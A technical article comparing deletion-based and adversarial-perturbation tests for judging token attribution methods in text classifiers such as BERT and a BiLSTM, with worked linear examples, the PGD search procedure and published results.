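In a linear model, replacing token i with a zero vector lowers the logit by wᵢ·eᵢ, which is gradient times input. The best possible ranking is therefore by gradient times input under zero-vector deletion, but by gradient norm under the perturbation test. Explaining the probability instead of the logit would multiply all the gradients by the same number, so neither ranking would change.

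Tripling the margin m triples ε(S) for every relevant set, so when an evaluator averages over sentences, those that the model classifies very confidently can dominate the average.

### A three-token example

In this example, a linear classifier has two numbers per embedding and no constant term. The first two tokens have the same embedding, as if one word occurred twice, but the weights differ by position. The original logit is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2.

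| Token | Weights | Embedding | Gradient times input | Logit after zeroing | Gradient norm | ε(S) for this token alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2/1 = 2.00 |

Deletion ranks token 1 first. Zeroing it flips the prediction and lowers the probability of the positive class from 0.88 to 0.27, a comprehensiveness of 0.61. Zeroing token 2 has no effect, but the perturbation test ranks it first because moving it by 0.50 reaches the decision boundary, while token 1 has to move by 0.67.

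For tokens 1 and 2 together, ‖w_S‖ is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the smallest perturbation has norm 0.40. For all three tokens, the norm is 0.39. The curves for the two rankings differ only at size one, and the area under the curve is 0.85 for the ranking 2, 1, 3 and 0.93 for the ranking 1, 2, 3.

Deletion and the perturbation test are both reasonable ways to judge which of the two tokens is more important, but they measure different things. At token 2's position, the model uses only the second number of the embedding, which is zero here. Token 2 therefore adds nothing to the current logit, but a small change to its embedding could have a large effect. Deletion measures what a token contributes compared with a reference value, while the perturbation test measures how much the prediction would change if the token's embedding moved.

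Each test's ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice. If the reference value were (0, −1) instead of zero, replacing token 2 would lower the logit by 4 and replacing token 1 would lower it by 3, so deletion would also rank token 2 first. The perturbation test needs no reference value, but it depends on the scale of the embeddings. Suppose a developer doubled the second number in every embedding and halved the corresponding weights. The model would give the same output for every sentence, and zeroing tokens would have the same effects. But ε(S) for token 2 would rise from 0.50 to 1.00, so the perturbation test would rank token 1 first.

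The ranking of tokens also depends on how length is defined. Hsieh and colleagues allow several definitions, but their experiments use ordinary Euclidean length. Under that definition, a token with weights (3, 3) has a lower ε(S) than one with weights (0, 4), because its weight vector is longer (4.24 versus 4). If ‖δ‖ were instead the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest perturbation would only need to change the number with the largest weight. That weight is 3 for the first token and 4 for the second, so the second would have the lower ε(S).

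The two tests also differ on token 3, which counts against the positive prediction. Zeroing it makes the model more confident, so its comprehensiveness is negative. The perturbation test ignores which way a token currently pushes the prediction. Pushing token 3 further in the same direction would flip the prediction, and if it had a larger weight, it could rank first. Yin and colleagues describe a sentence that a model classified as positive even though it contained the word "hate". Removing "hate" would hardly weaken the prediction, but making it more negative could reverse it, so the perturbation test can count the word as important.

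### What changes in a non-linear model

In a neural network, the gradient varies from point to point and the decision boundary is usually curved. Replacing the weights in m / ‖w_S‖ with the gradient at the original input therefore gives only an estimate, which can be badly wrong.

The toy network of Shrikumar and colleagues is an extreme case. Its output rises with the sum of two inputs until that sum reaches 1. Suppose the class changes when the output falls below 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, so the formula would divide by zero and put the boundary infinitely far away. The boundary is actually 1.5 away if only one input moves, and 1.06 away if both do.

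Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues account for the boundary's curvature by repeating the linear estimate. Their attack moves to where the estimate places the boundary, recomputes the gradient there, and continues until the predicted class changes. It usually finds a short perturbation, but not necessarily the shortest. The shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) found that the attack's perturbations did not always do so. Hsieh and colleagues and Yin and colleagues instead estimate ε(S) with PGD and a binary search.

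The linear result still predicts some of the behavior of real networks. In Yin and colleagues' experiments with a recurrent network, gradient times input scored better than gradient norm on comprehensiveness, but worse on the perturbation test, on all three datasets. On film reviews, gradient times input had a comprehensiveness score of 0.520, compared with 0.196 for gradient norm. Its area under the perturbation curve, where lower is better, was 4.327, compared with 3.448 for gradient norm.

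For BERT, gradient norm again scored best on the perturbation test on every dataset, but it also scored best on comprehensiveness, with 0.371 against 0.257 on film reviews. Yin and colleagues suspect that saturation is the cause, because multiplying near-zero gradients by the embedding lets positive and negative terms cancel out, but they say this still needs checking. They also replaced removed tokens with a padding token rather than a zero vector, so the linear result would not apply exactly even to a linear model.

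The linear case also suggests why the plain gradient does well on this test. On Yahoo! Answers, its ε(S) score of 2.91 was the best of any existing method that Hsieh and colleagues tried, compared with 3.14 for integrated gradients and 4.04 for occlusion. They conjecture that the gradient benefits from having no reference value. A simpler explanation is that gradient norm is the exact solution whenever the model is roughly linear between the input and the boundary.

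### Does a good perturbation score imply a good deletion score?

Hsieh and colleagues argue that the two kinds of test are connected, using two scores common in image research. The deletion score is the model's output after the relevant set is removed, so lower is better. The insertion score is the output with only the relevant set present, so higher is better. Subtracting these scores from the original probability gives comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively. Removing tokens is one possible change, and an adversarial perturbation is the worst possible change, so they conclude that optimising ε(S̄) and ε(S) "could roughly be seen as optimizing a lower bound" for insertion and deletion, respectively.

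The argument works for insertion as long as the removal is a small enough change. Suppose ε(S̄) is 2, and replacing all the other tokens with zeros moves their embeddings by a total length of 1.5. No change to those embeddings shorter than 2 can alter the predicted class, so it stays the same after the removal. A higher ε(S̄) extends this guarantee to larger removals. The guarantee applies only to the class, whose probability may still fall.

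The prediction is guaranteed not to change only for perturbations smaller than ε(S̄), and removing most of a sentence is usually a larger change than that. In the three-token example, suppose the relevant set may contain only one token. Choosing token 1 leaves tokens 2 and 3 open to attack and gives ε(S̄) = 2/√17 = 0.49. Choosing token 2 gives 2/√10 = 0.63, so token 2 is the better choice by this measure. But token 1 by itself produces a logit of 3, or a probability of 0.95, while token 2 by itself produces a logit of 0, or a probability of 0.5. Removing the other two tokens moves the embeddings by 1.41, more than twice either distance.

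For deletion, the argument fails even when the removal is small. The lowest output that any change to S can produce is a lower bound on the deletion score. A good deletion score is low, but lowering this bound only makes a low score possible. For example, moving token 2 by 0.50 in the most damaging direction reaches the boundary, but zeroing the token moves it by 1.00 at a right angle to that direction and leaves the logit at 2.

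If removing S flips the prediction, ε(S) is at most the length of that removal, because the removal is one of the perturbations that change the prediction. For example, zeroing token 1 is a change of length 1 that flips the prediction, and ε(S) for that token is 0.67.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Hsieh and colleagues designed the attribution method Greedy-AS to optimise their own measures. It builds the relevant set in steps, each time adding the features that most improve the measure, on average, when combined with random groups of other features. On Yahoo! Answers, with random word vectors as reference values, Greedy-AS had the best deletion score (1.56, compared with 2.07 for the next best methods). With zero vectors, it scored 4.60, which was worse than SHAP (1.52) and occlusion (3.81) but better than random rankings (6.30).

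Hsieh and colleagues attribute the result to matching reference values, since SHAP and occlusion also use zeros. This is plausible, but a bound that covered every kind of removal would have covered replacement with zeros too.

Fel and colleagues later ran both kinds of test on images, also with random reference values for deletion and insertion. On handwritten digits, Greedy-AS had the best ε(S) score of nine methods and the worst on both deletion and insertion. Their own method, EVA, computes guaranteed limits on how far a region of perturbations can change the output. It came second on ε(S) and first on deletion and insertion, so one method can do well on both kinds of test.

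Hsieh and colleagues had found that Greedy-AS performed best on deletion and insertion for the same set of digits, also with random reference values. They used a convolutional network and scored individual pixels, whereas Fel and colleagues used a fully connected network and scored the cells of a 12-by-12 grid. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

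## Computing the smallest perturbation

Hsieh and colleagues note that computing ε(S) exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, so the known exact algorithms become impractically slow as the network grows. Like Yin and colleagues, they therefore estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that looks for a successful perturbation within a fixed distance. Both groups repeat the attack at different distances to find the shortest one at which it succeeds.

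### The algorithm

For one sentence and one attribution method, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the unaltered sentence and store the predicted class y.
2. Take the top-ranked tokens, for example the top 10%, as the relevant set S.
3. Choose a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit at which the attack succeeds. Set the radius R halfway between them.
4. Start with δ = 0 and repeat up to 100 times:
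   - Compute the gradient g of the margin (the logit of class y minus the highest logit of any other class) with respect to the embeddings.
   - Set g to zero for every token outside S.
   - Take a step of size α against the gradient: δ ← δ − α·g/‖g‖.
   - If ‖δ‖ is greater than R, multiply δ by R/‖δ‖. This pulls δ back into a ball of radius R.
   - Run the model on e(x) + δ. If it no longer predicts y, record ‖δ‖ and stop.
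5. If the attack succeeded, make R the new upper limit. Otherwise, make it the new lower limit. Return to step 4 with the new midpoint until the limits are close together.
6. Report the smallest recorded norm as the estimate of ε(S).
7. Repeat for the other set sizes, compute the area under the curve, and average over sentences.

The evaluator should set g to zero outside S before dividing by the length of the result. If the part of the gradient in S is 5% as long as the whole gradient, dividing first would shorten every step to 0.05α. The attack would then be weakest on the relevant sets with the smallest gradients.

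The three-token linear classifier shows how the search narrows. Its logit starts at 2 and falls by 4 for every unit that token 2 moves in the worst direction, so the true ε(S) for that token is 0.50. With limits of 0 and 1.5 and a step size of 1.0, the first five attacks go like this:

| Attack | Radius | Logit reached | Prediction changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | −1.00 | yes |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.50 | no |
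| 3 | 0.563 | −0.25 | yes |
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.13 | no |
| 5 | 0.516 | −0.06 | yes |

The answer now lies between 0.469 and 0.516. Each further attack halves the gap, and after ten attacks it is about 0.0015.

### The published settings

| Setting | Hsieh and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD steps | 100 | 100 |
| Step size | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Set sizes | 5 to 45% of features for images, top five keywords for text | 10 to 50% of tokens for classifiers, 10 to 30% for the parser |
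| Examples | 100 per dataset | 200 per classification dataset, half from each class, and 100 sentences for the parser |
| Norm | Euclidean, over all of S | the same |

Yin and colleagues also repeated their classification experiments on three copies of each model, trained from different random starting points, and averaged the results.

The listed settings omit the number of binary search rounds and don't specify whether the attack divides the gradient by its length, as in step 4 above, or uses the raw gradient. Both groups released their code, so anyone reproducing their numbers can check these details there.

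### Steps that are too large or too small

Hsieh and colleagues chose their settings to get the lowest estimates of ε(S) efficiently on their own models, so the same step size may not suit another model. Yin and colleagues used a step size of 1.0 for both BERT and their recurrent network, even though the areas for gradient norm were six to ten times larger for the recurrent network.

If the attack divides the gradient by its length, a step of 1.0 can be larger than the radius, so the first step leaves the ball and the projection pulls it back to the surface. When the radius is below 0.5, every step ends outside the ball, so the attack tests only points on the surface. In a linear model, the first step already finds the worst point at that radius, but in a curved model the attack may jump over the region where the prediction changes.

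Suppose S holds a single number, and the prediction changes only if that number rises by between 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose also that the gradient always leads towards 0.45. At a radius of 0.8, an attack with steps of 1.0 tests 0.8, then −0.2, then 0.8 again, and never lands between 0.3 and 0.6. The binary search responds to this failure by increasing the radius. At 1.2 and 1.4, the attack alternates between 1.0 and 0, so it fails again, and the search moves further from the true answer of 0.3. An attack with steps of 0.1 would succeed on its fourth step.

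With raw gradients, the same step size of 1.0 could be much too small. Each step would move δ by the length of the gradient, which was only about 0.001 for "funny" in the BERT example. If the gradient stayed that small, 100 steps would cover a distance of 0.1.

The typical radius is also unclear from the published areas. For BERT on film reviews, gradient norm had an area of 0.546. This gives an average radius of about 1.4 if the horizontal axis runs from 0.1 to 0.5, or about 0.14 if it runs from 1 to 5. In the second case, a step of 1.0 is about seven times the average radius.

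Tying the step size to the radius is safer. Yin and colleagues did this in their PGD-based attribution methods, using 50 steps, each one-fifth of the radius. Reducing the step size during the attack also helps, because large early steps cover distance and small later ones can settle near the boundary.

### Choosing the embedding layer

For each token, BERT sums three vectors representing the word, its position and its text segment. It then normalises the sum by subtracting the mean of its numbers and dividing by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. An evaluator can perturb either the word embedding or the normalised vector. Yin and colleagues consider only word embeddings when they explain BERT, so their perturbations presumably enter before normalisation.

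The distances depend on whether the attack comes before or after normalisation. Before normalisation, adding the same amount to every number in a token's summed vector has no effect, because the model subtracts it again. The model also divides by the standard deviation of those numbers, which makes a small change about 20 times larger if the standard deviation is 0.05, and about 10 times larger if it is 0.10. A token with the smaller standard deviation may therefore look more sensitive than one with the larger when the attack comes before normalisation, but not when it comes after.

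The definition of ε(S) gives no reason to prefer either layer. The evaluator should use the same layer for every attribution method and report which one. Gradient-based methods should also take their gradients at that layer, since gradient norm has its advantage on this test only when the gradient is taken with respect to the values the attack perturbs.

Some models have inputs that make little sense to perturb. In the parser, each token's vector joins a word embedding to an embedding of its part of speech (noun, verb and so on), and Yin and colleagues perturbed only the word embedding.

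### One norm for the whole set or one per token

Both groups measure the length of the whole perturbation, so a single limit applies to all the tokens in S together. An evaluator could instead let every token move by up to the same distance r and search for the smallest r that changes the prediction. The projection would then shorten each token's perturbation separately.

The two options can disagree about which set is better. In a linear model with margin m, the shared budget gives m divided by the square root of the sum of the squared gradient norms. The separate budgets give m divided by the plain sum of the gradient norms. With a margin of 2 and two tokens in each set:

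| Gradient norms in S | Shared budget | Separate budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 3.5 and 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

A shared budget slightly favours the set with one very sensitive token, because the attack can use nearly all of it on that token, whereas separate budgets favour the set with two fairly sensitive tokens. An evaluator who wants every token in the relevant set to matter might therefore prefer separate budgets, although the results would not be comparable with the published ones.

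### When no attack succeeds

Sometimes the attack fails even at the largest radius the evaluator tries, but the evaluator must still record a result for S. The attack can fail because S contains only tokens that don't affect the model's output, or because the attack is weak.

Suppose the estimates for four sentences are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and every attack on a fifth sentence fails. Recording the largest radius for the fifth sentence makes the average depend on an arbitrary limit. The average is 1.46 if the limit is 5 and 2.46 if the limit is 10. Leaving out the fifth sentence gives an average of 0.58, which improves the attribution method's score by dropping its worst result. It also compares methods on different sentences.

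The median avoids most of this problem. If the evaluator counts a failed attack as an infinitely large perturbation, the median of the five results is 0.6 whatever the limit, and it stays finite as long as fewer than half the attacks fail. The median also reduces the influence of sentences that the model classifies very confidently. Reporting each method's number of failures alongside the median would show whether the method often picks sets that the attack can't use.

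### An attack gives only an upper bound

If a perturbation changes the prediction, ε(S) is no larger than the length of that perturbation. Fel and colleagues point out that an attack can fail even when a successful perturbation exists, so a failed attack gives no lower bound on ε(S). PGD therefore gives only an upper bound, and the gap between this bound and the true value can differ from one relevant set to another.

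This can reverse the ranking of two sets. Suppose the true values are 0.5 for set A and 0.7 for set B. If the attack finds perturbations of length 0.9 for A and 0.75 for B, then B gets the better score even though A is the better set. Fel and colleagues suspect a related bias in favour of Greedy-AS, which uses PGD to choose its relevant sets. Such a method may pick features on which PGD works well, even if another set has a lower true ε(S).

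Several results should make an evaluator suspicious of the attack:

- The estimate rises when S grows, although the true value can't.
- The attack succeeds at one radius and fails at a larger one. The larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one.
- The estimate is longer than a change already known to flip the prediction, such as replacing the tokens in S with zeros.
- The estimate changes noticeably with the step size, the number of steps or the starting point.
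- The gradient is close to zero and δ hardly moves.

The evaluator can correct the first problem without extra computation. The top 10% of tokens are also part of the top 20%, so a perturbation that worked for the smaller set is also valid for the larger one. The evaluator can therefore carry over the best result so far, but should first record how often the raw estimates rose, since this is useful evidence about the attack.

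Vanishing gradients have two causes, which need different solutions. The first is converting logits into probabilities. With two classes, the gradient of the predicted class's probability p is the gradient of the margin multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is about 0.04 when p is 0.96 and 0.001 when p is 0.999, so an attack that uses raw gradients of the probability slows down on confident predictions. Using the gradient of the margin instead avoids this. Dividing the probability gradient by its length also works with two classes, because it has the same direction as the margin gradient.

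The second cause is a flat region in the network itself, as in the toy network of Shrikumar and colleagues when both inputs are 1. The gradient there is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. Random restarts can help because each one starts the attack from a different place in the ball. If the radius is 1.1, a random start on the edge of the circle lands on the slope about 28% of the time, so ten restarts all miss it only about 4% of the time. Restarts are less reliable for text because there are hundreds of numbers to perturb, and a random direction is usually almost at right angles to the useful one.

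### Attacks designed to find short perturbations

PGD looks for the most damaging perturbation within a given radius, so it needs a binary search to estimate the smallest norm. Minimum-norm attacks look for the shortest successful perturbation directly. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, describe several kinds:

- The Carlini and Wagner attack minimises a weighted combination of the perturbation's length and the margin. It needs many steps because the best weight differs between inputs.
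- The Brendel and Bethge attack and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) move along the decision boundary towards the original input. The first needs a starting point that the model already classifies differently.
- Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN) takes PGD-like steps and adjusts the radius as it goes. It works only with Euclidean length.

Their own attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), extends the idea behind DDN to other definitions of length. Until it finds a successful perturbation, it uses the linear formula to estimate the distance to the boundary and sets the radius accordingly. After that, it shrinks the radius by a small percentage whenever the current perturbation changes the prediction and enlarges it whenever it doesn't. δ therefore moves back and forth across the boundary, and it settles on a short perturbation as these adjustments become smaller. FMN also divides the gradient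 by its length, reduces its step size and uses the margin as its loss.

Pintor and colleagues found that, on images, FMN was about as good as the best existing attacks for Euclidean length and better than existing attacks for the other definitions of length they tested. The perturbation test normally uses Euclidean length, so FMN's main advantage is that it replaces the binary search with a single run.

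To use such an attack on text, an evaluator would have to set the gradient to zero outside S and remove the step that clips values to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping makes sense for pixels but would erase the negative numbers in an embedding. The evaluator should also supply the model's own prediction as the original class, since attack software often uses the correct label by default. With the correct label, the attack would count as already successful on every misclassified sentence and return a norm of zero. Yin and colleagues' recurrent network classified 84.2% of film reviews correctly, so this mistake would affect about one review in six.

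Software errors are a concern even without these changes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers and found five programming errors. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave significantly different results. Many implementations also return the last perturbation they tried, which isn't necessarily the shortest successful one. The evaluator can check an implementation by running it on a linear classifier and comparing the result with the exact value, m / ‖w_S‖.

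Cinà and colleagues judge each attack against the shortest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image, which is the best available estimate of the true minimum. The same approach would work for ε(S). Running several attacks and keeping the shortest result can only tighten the upper bound. The attacks should differ in kind, though, because Pintor and colleagues warn that many are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together.

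### Certified lower bounds

Verification methods bound ε(S) from below by proving that no perturbation shorter than some distance can change the prediction. If the proven lower bound for set A is higher than the upper bound from an attack on set B, then ε(B) is certainly lower than ε(A).

Yin and colleagues built an attribution method using linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, a verification technique from 2020 work by Shi, Xu and others. The technique replaces the network with linear functions that are guaranteed to lie above or below its output everywhere in a ball. It could also provide lower bounds for the test.

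Many networks contain neurons that return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the input z to such a neuron can vary between −1 and 3 for perturbations within the ball. The straight line 0.75z + 0.75 is never below the neuron's output in this range. The line is easy to handle mathematically but isn't exact, since when z is 0, the neuron returns 0 and the line gives 0.75. The method finds similar lines for the other neurons and combines them, layer by layer, into a linear function that never exceeds the margin within the ball.

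The rest of the calculation is the same as in the linear case. If the linear function has value c at the original input and weights W_S for the tokens in S, its minimum over perturbations of length at most R is c − R‖W_S‖. If this minimum is positive, no perturbation within that radius can change the prediction, so ε(S) is at least R. The evaluator can then search for the largest R that gives a positive minimum, recomputing the linear function each time because it depends on R.

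The inaccuracies add up over the layers, so the lower bound may be far below the true value. Fel and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits by calculating an upper limit on how far another class's score could rise above that of the predicted class. The simplest verification method gave an average limit of 4.58, while a combination of three methods gave 1.55. The true value was the same for both, so at least about two-thirds of the first limit was due to the method's imprecision. Hsieh and colleagues decided against verification for their evaluation because it was slow and often gave loose bounds.

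Model size is the other obstacle. Yin and colleagues applied the technique to their recurrent network and the parser, but report that the methods of the time could not handle deep transformer models like BERT. For a large image classifier, Fel and colleagues had to estimate the ranges of values at the second-to-last layer by sampling random perturbations, and used verification only for the rest of the network. This made the calculation feasible but gave up the guarantee, since random samples can miss the most extreme values. They expected verification methods to become more scalable, but neither group certified a model as large as BERT, so an evaluator who follows these papers has only the upper bound for a model of that size.

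### The cost of the test

If the binary search takes ten rounds, the settings of Yin and colleagues require

200 sentences × 5 set sizes × 10 radii × 100 steps = 1,000,000

forward and backward passes for each attribution method. (A forward pass runs the model, and a backward pass computes the gradient.) Comprehensiveness needs 200 × 5 = 1,000 forward passes for the same sentences and set sizes, plus 200 for the unaltered sentences.

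For BERT, Yin and colleagues compared nine rankings, including a random one, on three datasets and three copies of the model. With ten rounds per search, this comparison takes up to 81 million forward and backward passes, or about 22 hours if a graphics processor handles 1,000 passes per second. The amount of computation also limits how many sentences can be tested. Chan and colleagues tested each deletion metric on 8,000 pairs of explanations per model and dataset. The perturbation test would take up to 80 million passes for the same number of pairs.

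These figures are upper limits, because an attack can stop as soon as the prediction changes. The evaluator can also process many sentences at once and use the result for a smaller set as the upper limit for a larger one. A minimum-norm attack that needed 100 steps would reduce the million passes to 100,000, still about 100 times as many as comprehensiveness requires.

The test also requires more access to the model than token removal does. Hsieh and colleagues note that some attacks use only the model's decisions, which makes the test possible for models without gradients, such as decision trees. But for a language model, the evaluator still has to feed in altered embeddings, which an online service that accepts only text doesn't allow.

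## What the published comparisons found

Hsieh et al. and Yin et al. each ran both kinds of test on the same explanations of text. Each group also tested its own new attribution methods, built from adversarial perturbations, and these took most of the top places on the perturbation test.

### Attribution methods built from adversarial perturbations

Vanilla PGD (VaPGD) and PGD times input (PGDInp) start from the sentence's embeddings, e⁽⁰⁾, and take repeated steps that lower the score s of the predicted class:

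e⁽ʲ⁾ = P(e⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ − α∇s(e⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾))

Here α is the step size, and P pulls the result back into a ball of fixed radius. All the tokens can move at once, and the prediction doesn't have to change. After t steps, token i gets one of two scores:

vanilla PGD = ‖eᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ − eᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖

PGD times input = (eᵢ⁽⁰⁾ − eᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾)·eᵢ⁽⁰⁾

The first PGD method scores each token by how far the attack moved it. The second method's score also depends on direction, and is positive when the attack pushed the token against its own embedding. After a single step, each token has moved in proportion to its gradient, so the two methods rank tokens exactly as gradient norm and gradient times input do. In a linear model this stays true after any number of steps, so the PGD methods can differ from their gradient counterparts only where the model is nonlinear.

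Yin and colleagues built the Certify method on the verification technique described earlier, so it has no results for BERT. Certify scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's embedding and the certified linear function's weights. This is gradient times input with those weights in place of the gradient.

Greedy-AS, from Hsieh and colleagues, searches directly for the relevant set with the lowest ε(S). The obvious way to do this is to add whichever token lowers ε(S) most, one at a time, but that ignores tokens that only work together. Take three tokens with these invented values:

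| Set S | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε(S) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A plain greedy search starts with A and then can't reach the best pair, B and C. Greedy-AS instead fits a linear regression that predicts ε(S) from which tokens are in S. The best fit to these seven values is

ε(S) ≈ 1.45 − 0.24·[A in S] − 0.36·[B in S] − 0.36·[C in S]

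B and C have the more negative weights, so Greedy-AS picks one of them first. It then repeats the regression with that token fixed in S and picks the other. When the regression covers every possible set, each weight is the token's Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting power that is related to the Shapley value. It is the average change from adding the token to a set of the other tokens, with every set counted equally.

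Most of the improvement over random rankings comes from the regression. On handwritten digits, the plain greedy search scored 171.56 on ε(S), not far from the 193.75 for random rankings. A single regression without the step-by-step selection scored 83.59, and the full method scored 82.81.

Each regression uses 5,000 random sets, and each set needs its own estimate of ε(S). Fel and colleagues report that one explanation requires more than 50,000 adversarial examples. Hsieh and colleagues measured 136 seconds to explain one ImageNet photograph, compared with 0.02 seconds for the gradient.

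### Questions from Yahoo! Answers

The classifier here was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions. Lower values are better in the first three columns of the table, and higher values are better in the last.

| Method | Perturbation test | Deletion, random vectors | Deletion, zero vectors | Match with people's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 2.41 | 1.56 | 4.60 | 0.76 |
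| Gradient | 2.91 | 2.57 | 5.28 | 0.71 |
| Counterfactual | 2.96 | 2.35 | 5.83 | 0.67 |
| Expected gradients | 2.99 | 2.07 | 5.12 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.14 | 2.96 | 5.64 | 0.61 |
| SHAP | 3.34 | 2.23 | 1.52 | 0.64 |
| Leave-one-out | 4.04 | 2.07 | 3.81 | 0.56 |
| Random | 7.64 | 2.63 | 6.30 | 0.25 |

Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The counterfactual method searches for the nearest input that gets a different prediction, while limiting how many features may change.

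The gradient scores best among the older methods on the perturbation test, but on deletion with random vectors it scores 2.57, barely better than a random ranking at 2.63. Integrated gradients does worse than random on deletion. Leave-one-out has the worst perturbation score of any method, excluding the random ranking, but ties for second on deletion.

Among the six older methods, the rank correlation between the perturbation test and deletion is −0.46 with random vectors and −0.66 with zero vectors, so a method that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. These correlations, and the others below, are calculated here from the published averages. Six methods are very few for a correlation, though, and some of the gaps between scores are tiny. Hsieh and colleagues ran significance tests only on their image results, so we don't know whether the differences between 2.91 and 2.96,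 or between 2.57 and 2.63, are statistically significant.

The perturbation test separated real methods from random scores much more clearly than deletion with random vectors did. Every real method scored at most slightly more than half the random value on the perturbation test, while on the deletion test one real method scored worse than random and another scored close to random.

The last column comes from a user study in which thirty people with a computer science background marked the words most relevant to each sentence's correct category. Hsieh and colleagues measured how well each method's top five keywords matched the most frequently marked words. Across all eight rows, these match scores have a rank correlation of 0.90 with the perturbation test, 0.56 with deletion using random vectors and 0.26 with deletion using zero vectors.

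Agreement with people measures plausibility, so this result supports the perturbation test less strongly than it appears to. The participants also marked words for the correct category, whereas the classifier got 29% of its test sentences wrong. Hsieh and colleagues say their interpretation depends on people being able to pick the words responsible for the model's prediction, but Jacovi and Goldberg deny that people can do this.

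### Film reviews with two models

Yin and colleagues compared more methods on two models, BERT and a one-layer BiLSTM. Their results for SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, are below. Higher comprehensiveness scores and lower perturbation test scores are better.

| Method | BERT, comprehensiveness | BERT, perturbation test | BiLSTM, comprehensiveness | BiLSTM, perturbation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
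| Vanilla PGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.229 | 3.420 |
| Gradient norm | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.196 | 3.448 |
| PGD times input | 0.390 | 0.560 | 0.548 | 4.228 |
| Certify | – | – | 0.524 | 4.317 |
| Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.814 | 0.520 | 4.327 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.609 | 4.367 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.820 | 0.538 | 4.404 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.595 | 4.436 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.606 | 4.500 |
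| Random | 0.202 | 0.853 | 0.162 | 5.394 |

LIME has the best comprehensiveness for both models, and vanilla PGD has the best perturbation score for both. Results are similar on the other two datasets, Yelp reviews and AGNews articles. Vanilla PGD has the best perturbation score in all six combinations of model and dataset. LIME has the best comprehensiveness in four combinations and integrated gradients in the other two, both with the BiLSTM, so no method ranks first on both criteria in any combination.

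The deletion and perturbation tests differed most strikingly on gradient norm for the BiLSTM on AGNews. In the deletion test, its comprehensiveness was 0.061, no better than the 0.062 for random scores. In the perturbation test, it ranked second of ten, with 10.485 against 13.712 for random scores.

LIME's results depend on the dataset. For the BiLSTM on Yelp, its comprehensiveness dropped to 0.378, about half that of integrated gradients (0.780), and its perturbation score was the worst of any real method. Yelp reviews average 120 tokens and the film reviews 19, and Yin and colleagues gave LIME at most 800 altered copies of each input. That may be too few to estimate a weight for each of 120 tokens. However, LIME still had the best comprehensiveness for BERT on the same Yelp reviews.

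The clear separation from random scores on Yahoo! Answers did not carry over to BERT. On film reviews, DeepLIFT scored 0.820 on the perturbation test, compared with 0.853 for random scores. Its comprehensiveness was also poor, at 0.266 compared with 0.202 for random scores.

For the sentence "A very funny movie.", Yin and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.90 for PGD times input, which ranks "very" second, and 0.67 for vanilla PGD, which ranks "movie" second. Gradient norm scored 0.54 and gradient times input 0.33. The paper gives no perturbation scores for this sentence.

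### How far the two criteria agree

Yin and colleagues describe the correlation between criteria as relatively low in some cases but give no figure. Readers can calculate one from the published averages. A value of 1 would mean that comprehensiveness and the perturbation test rank the attribution methods in the same order, and −1 that they rank them in opposite orders.

| Rank correlation | SST-2 | Yelp | AGNews |
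|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all methods | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| BERT, without random | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| BiLSTM, all methods | −0.27 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| BiLSTM, without random | −0.75 | −0.44 | −0.45 |

The rows without random scores better show whether the criteria agree about the actual explanation methods, because any sensible test should rank random scores last. In these rows, the criteria agree weakly to moderately for BERT and disagree for the BiLSTM on all three datasets.

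Much of the disagreement comes from gradient norm and vanilla PGD, which are nearly the same method. They rank first and second on the perturbation test and near the bottom on comprehensiveness. Without these two and random scores, the BiLSTM correlations are −0.50 on film reviews, 0.16 on Yelp and 0.14 on AGNews. The negative correlation on Yelp and AGNews therefore depends entirely on that pair. The correlation on film reviews stays negative, but the seven remaining methods score so close together on the perturbation test (4.228 to 4.500) that their order may be partly noise.

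The linear case explains this pattern quite well. In that case, with zero vectors as the reference, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and, apart from sampling error, LIME would all give the same ranking as gradient times input, which is the best ranking for deletion. Vanilla PGD would give the same ranking as gradient norm, which is the best ranking for the perturbation test.

For the BiLSTM on film reviews, every method that multiplies by the embedding or removes tokens has a comprehensiveness between 0.52 and 0.61 and a perturbation score between 4.2 and 4.5, while the two methods that use only lengths have about 0.2 and 3.4. Certify and gradient times input differ by 0.004 on comprehensiveness and 0.010 on the perturbation test, so replacing the gradient with certified weights made almost no difference.

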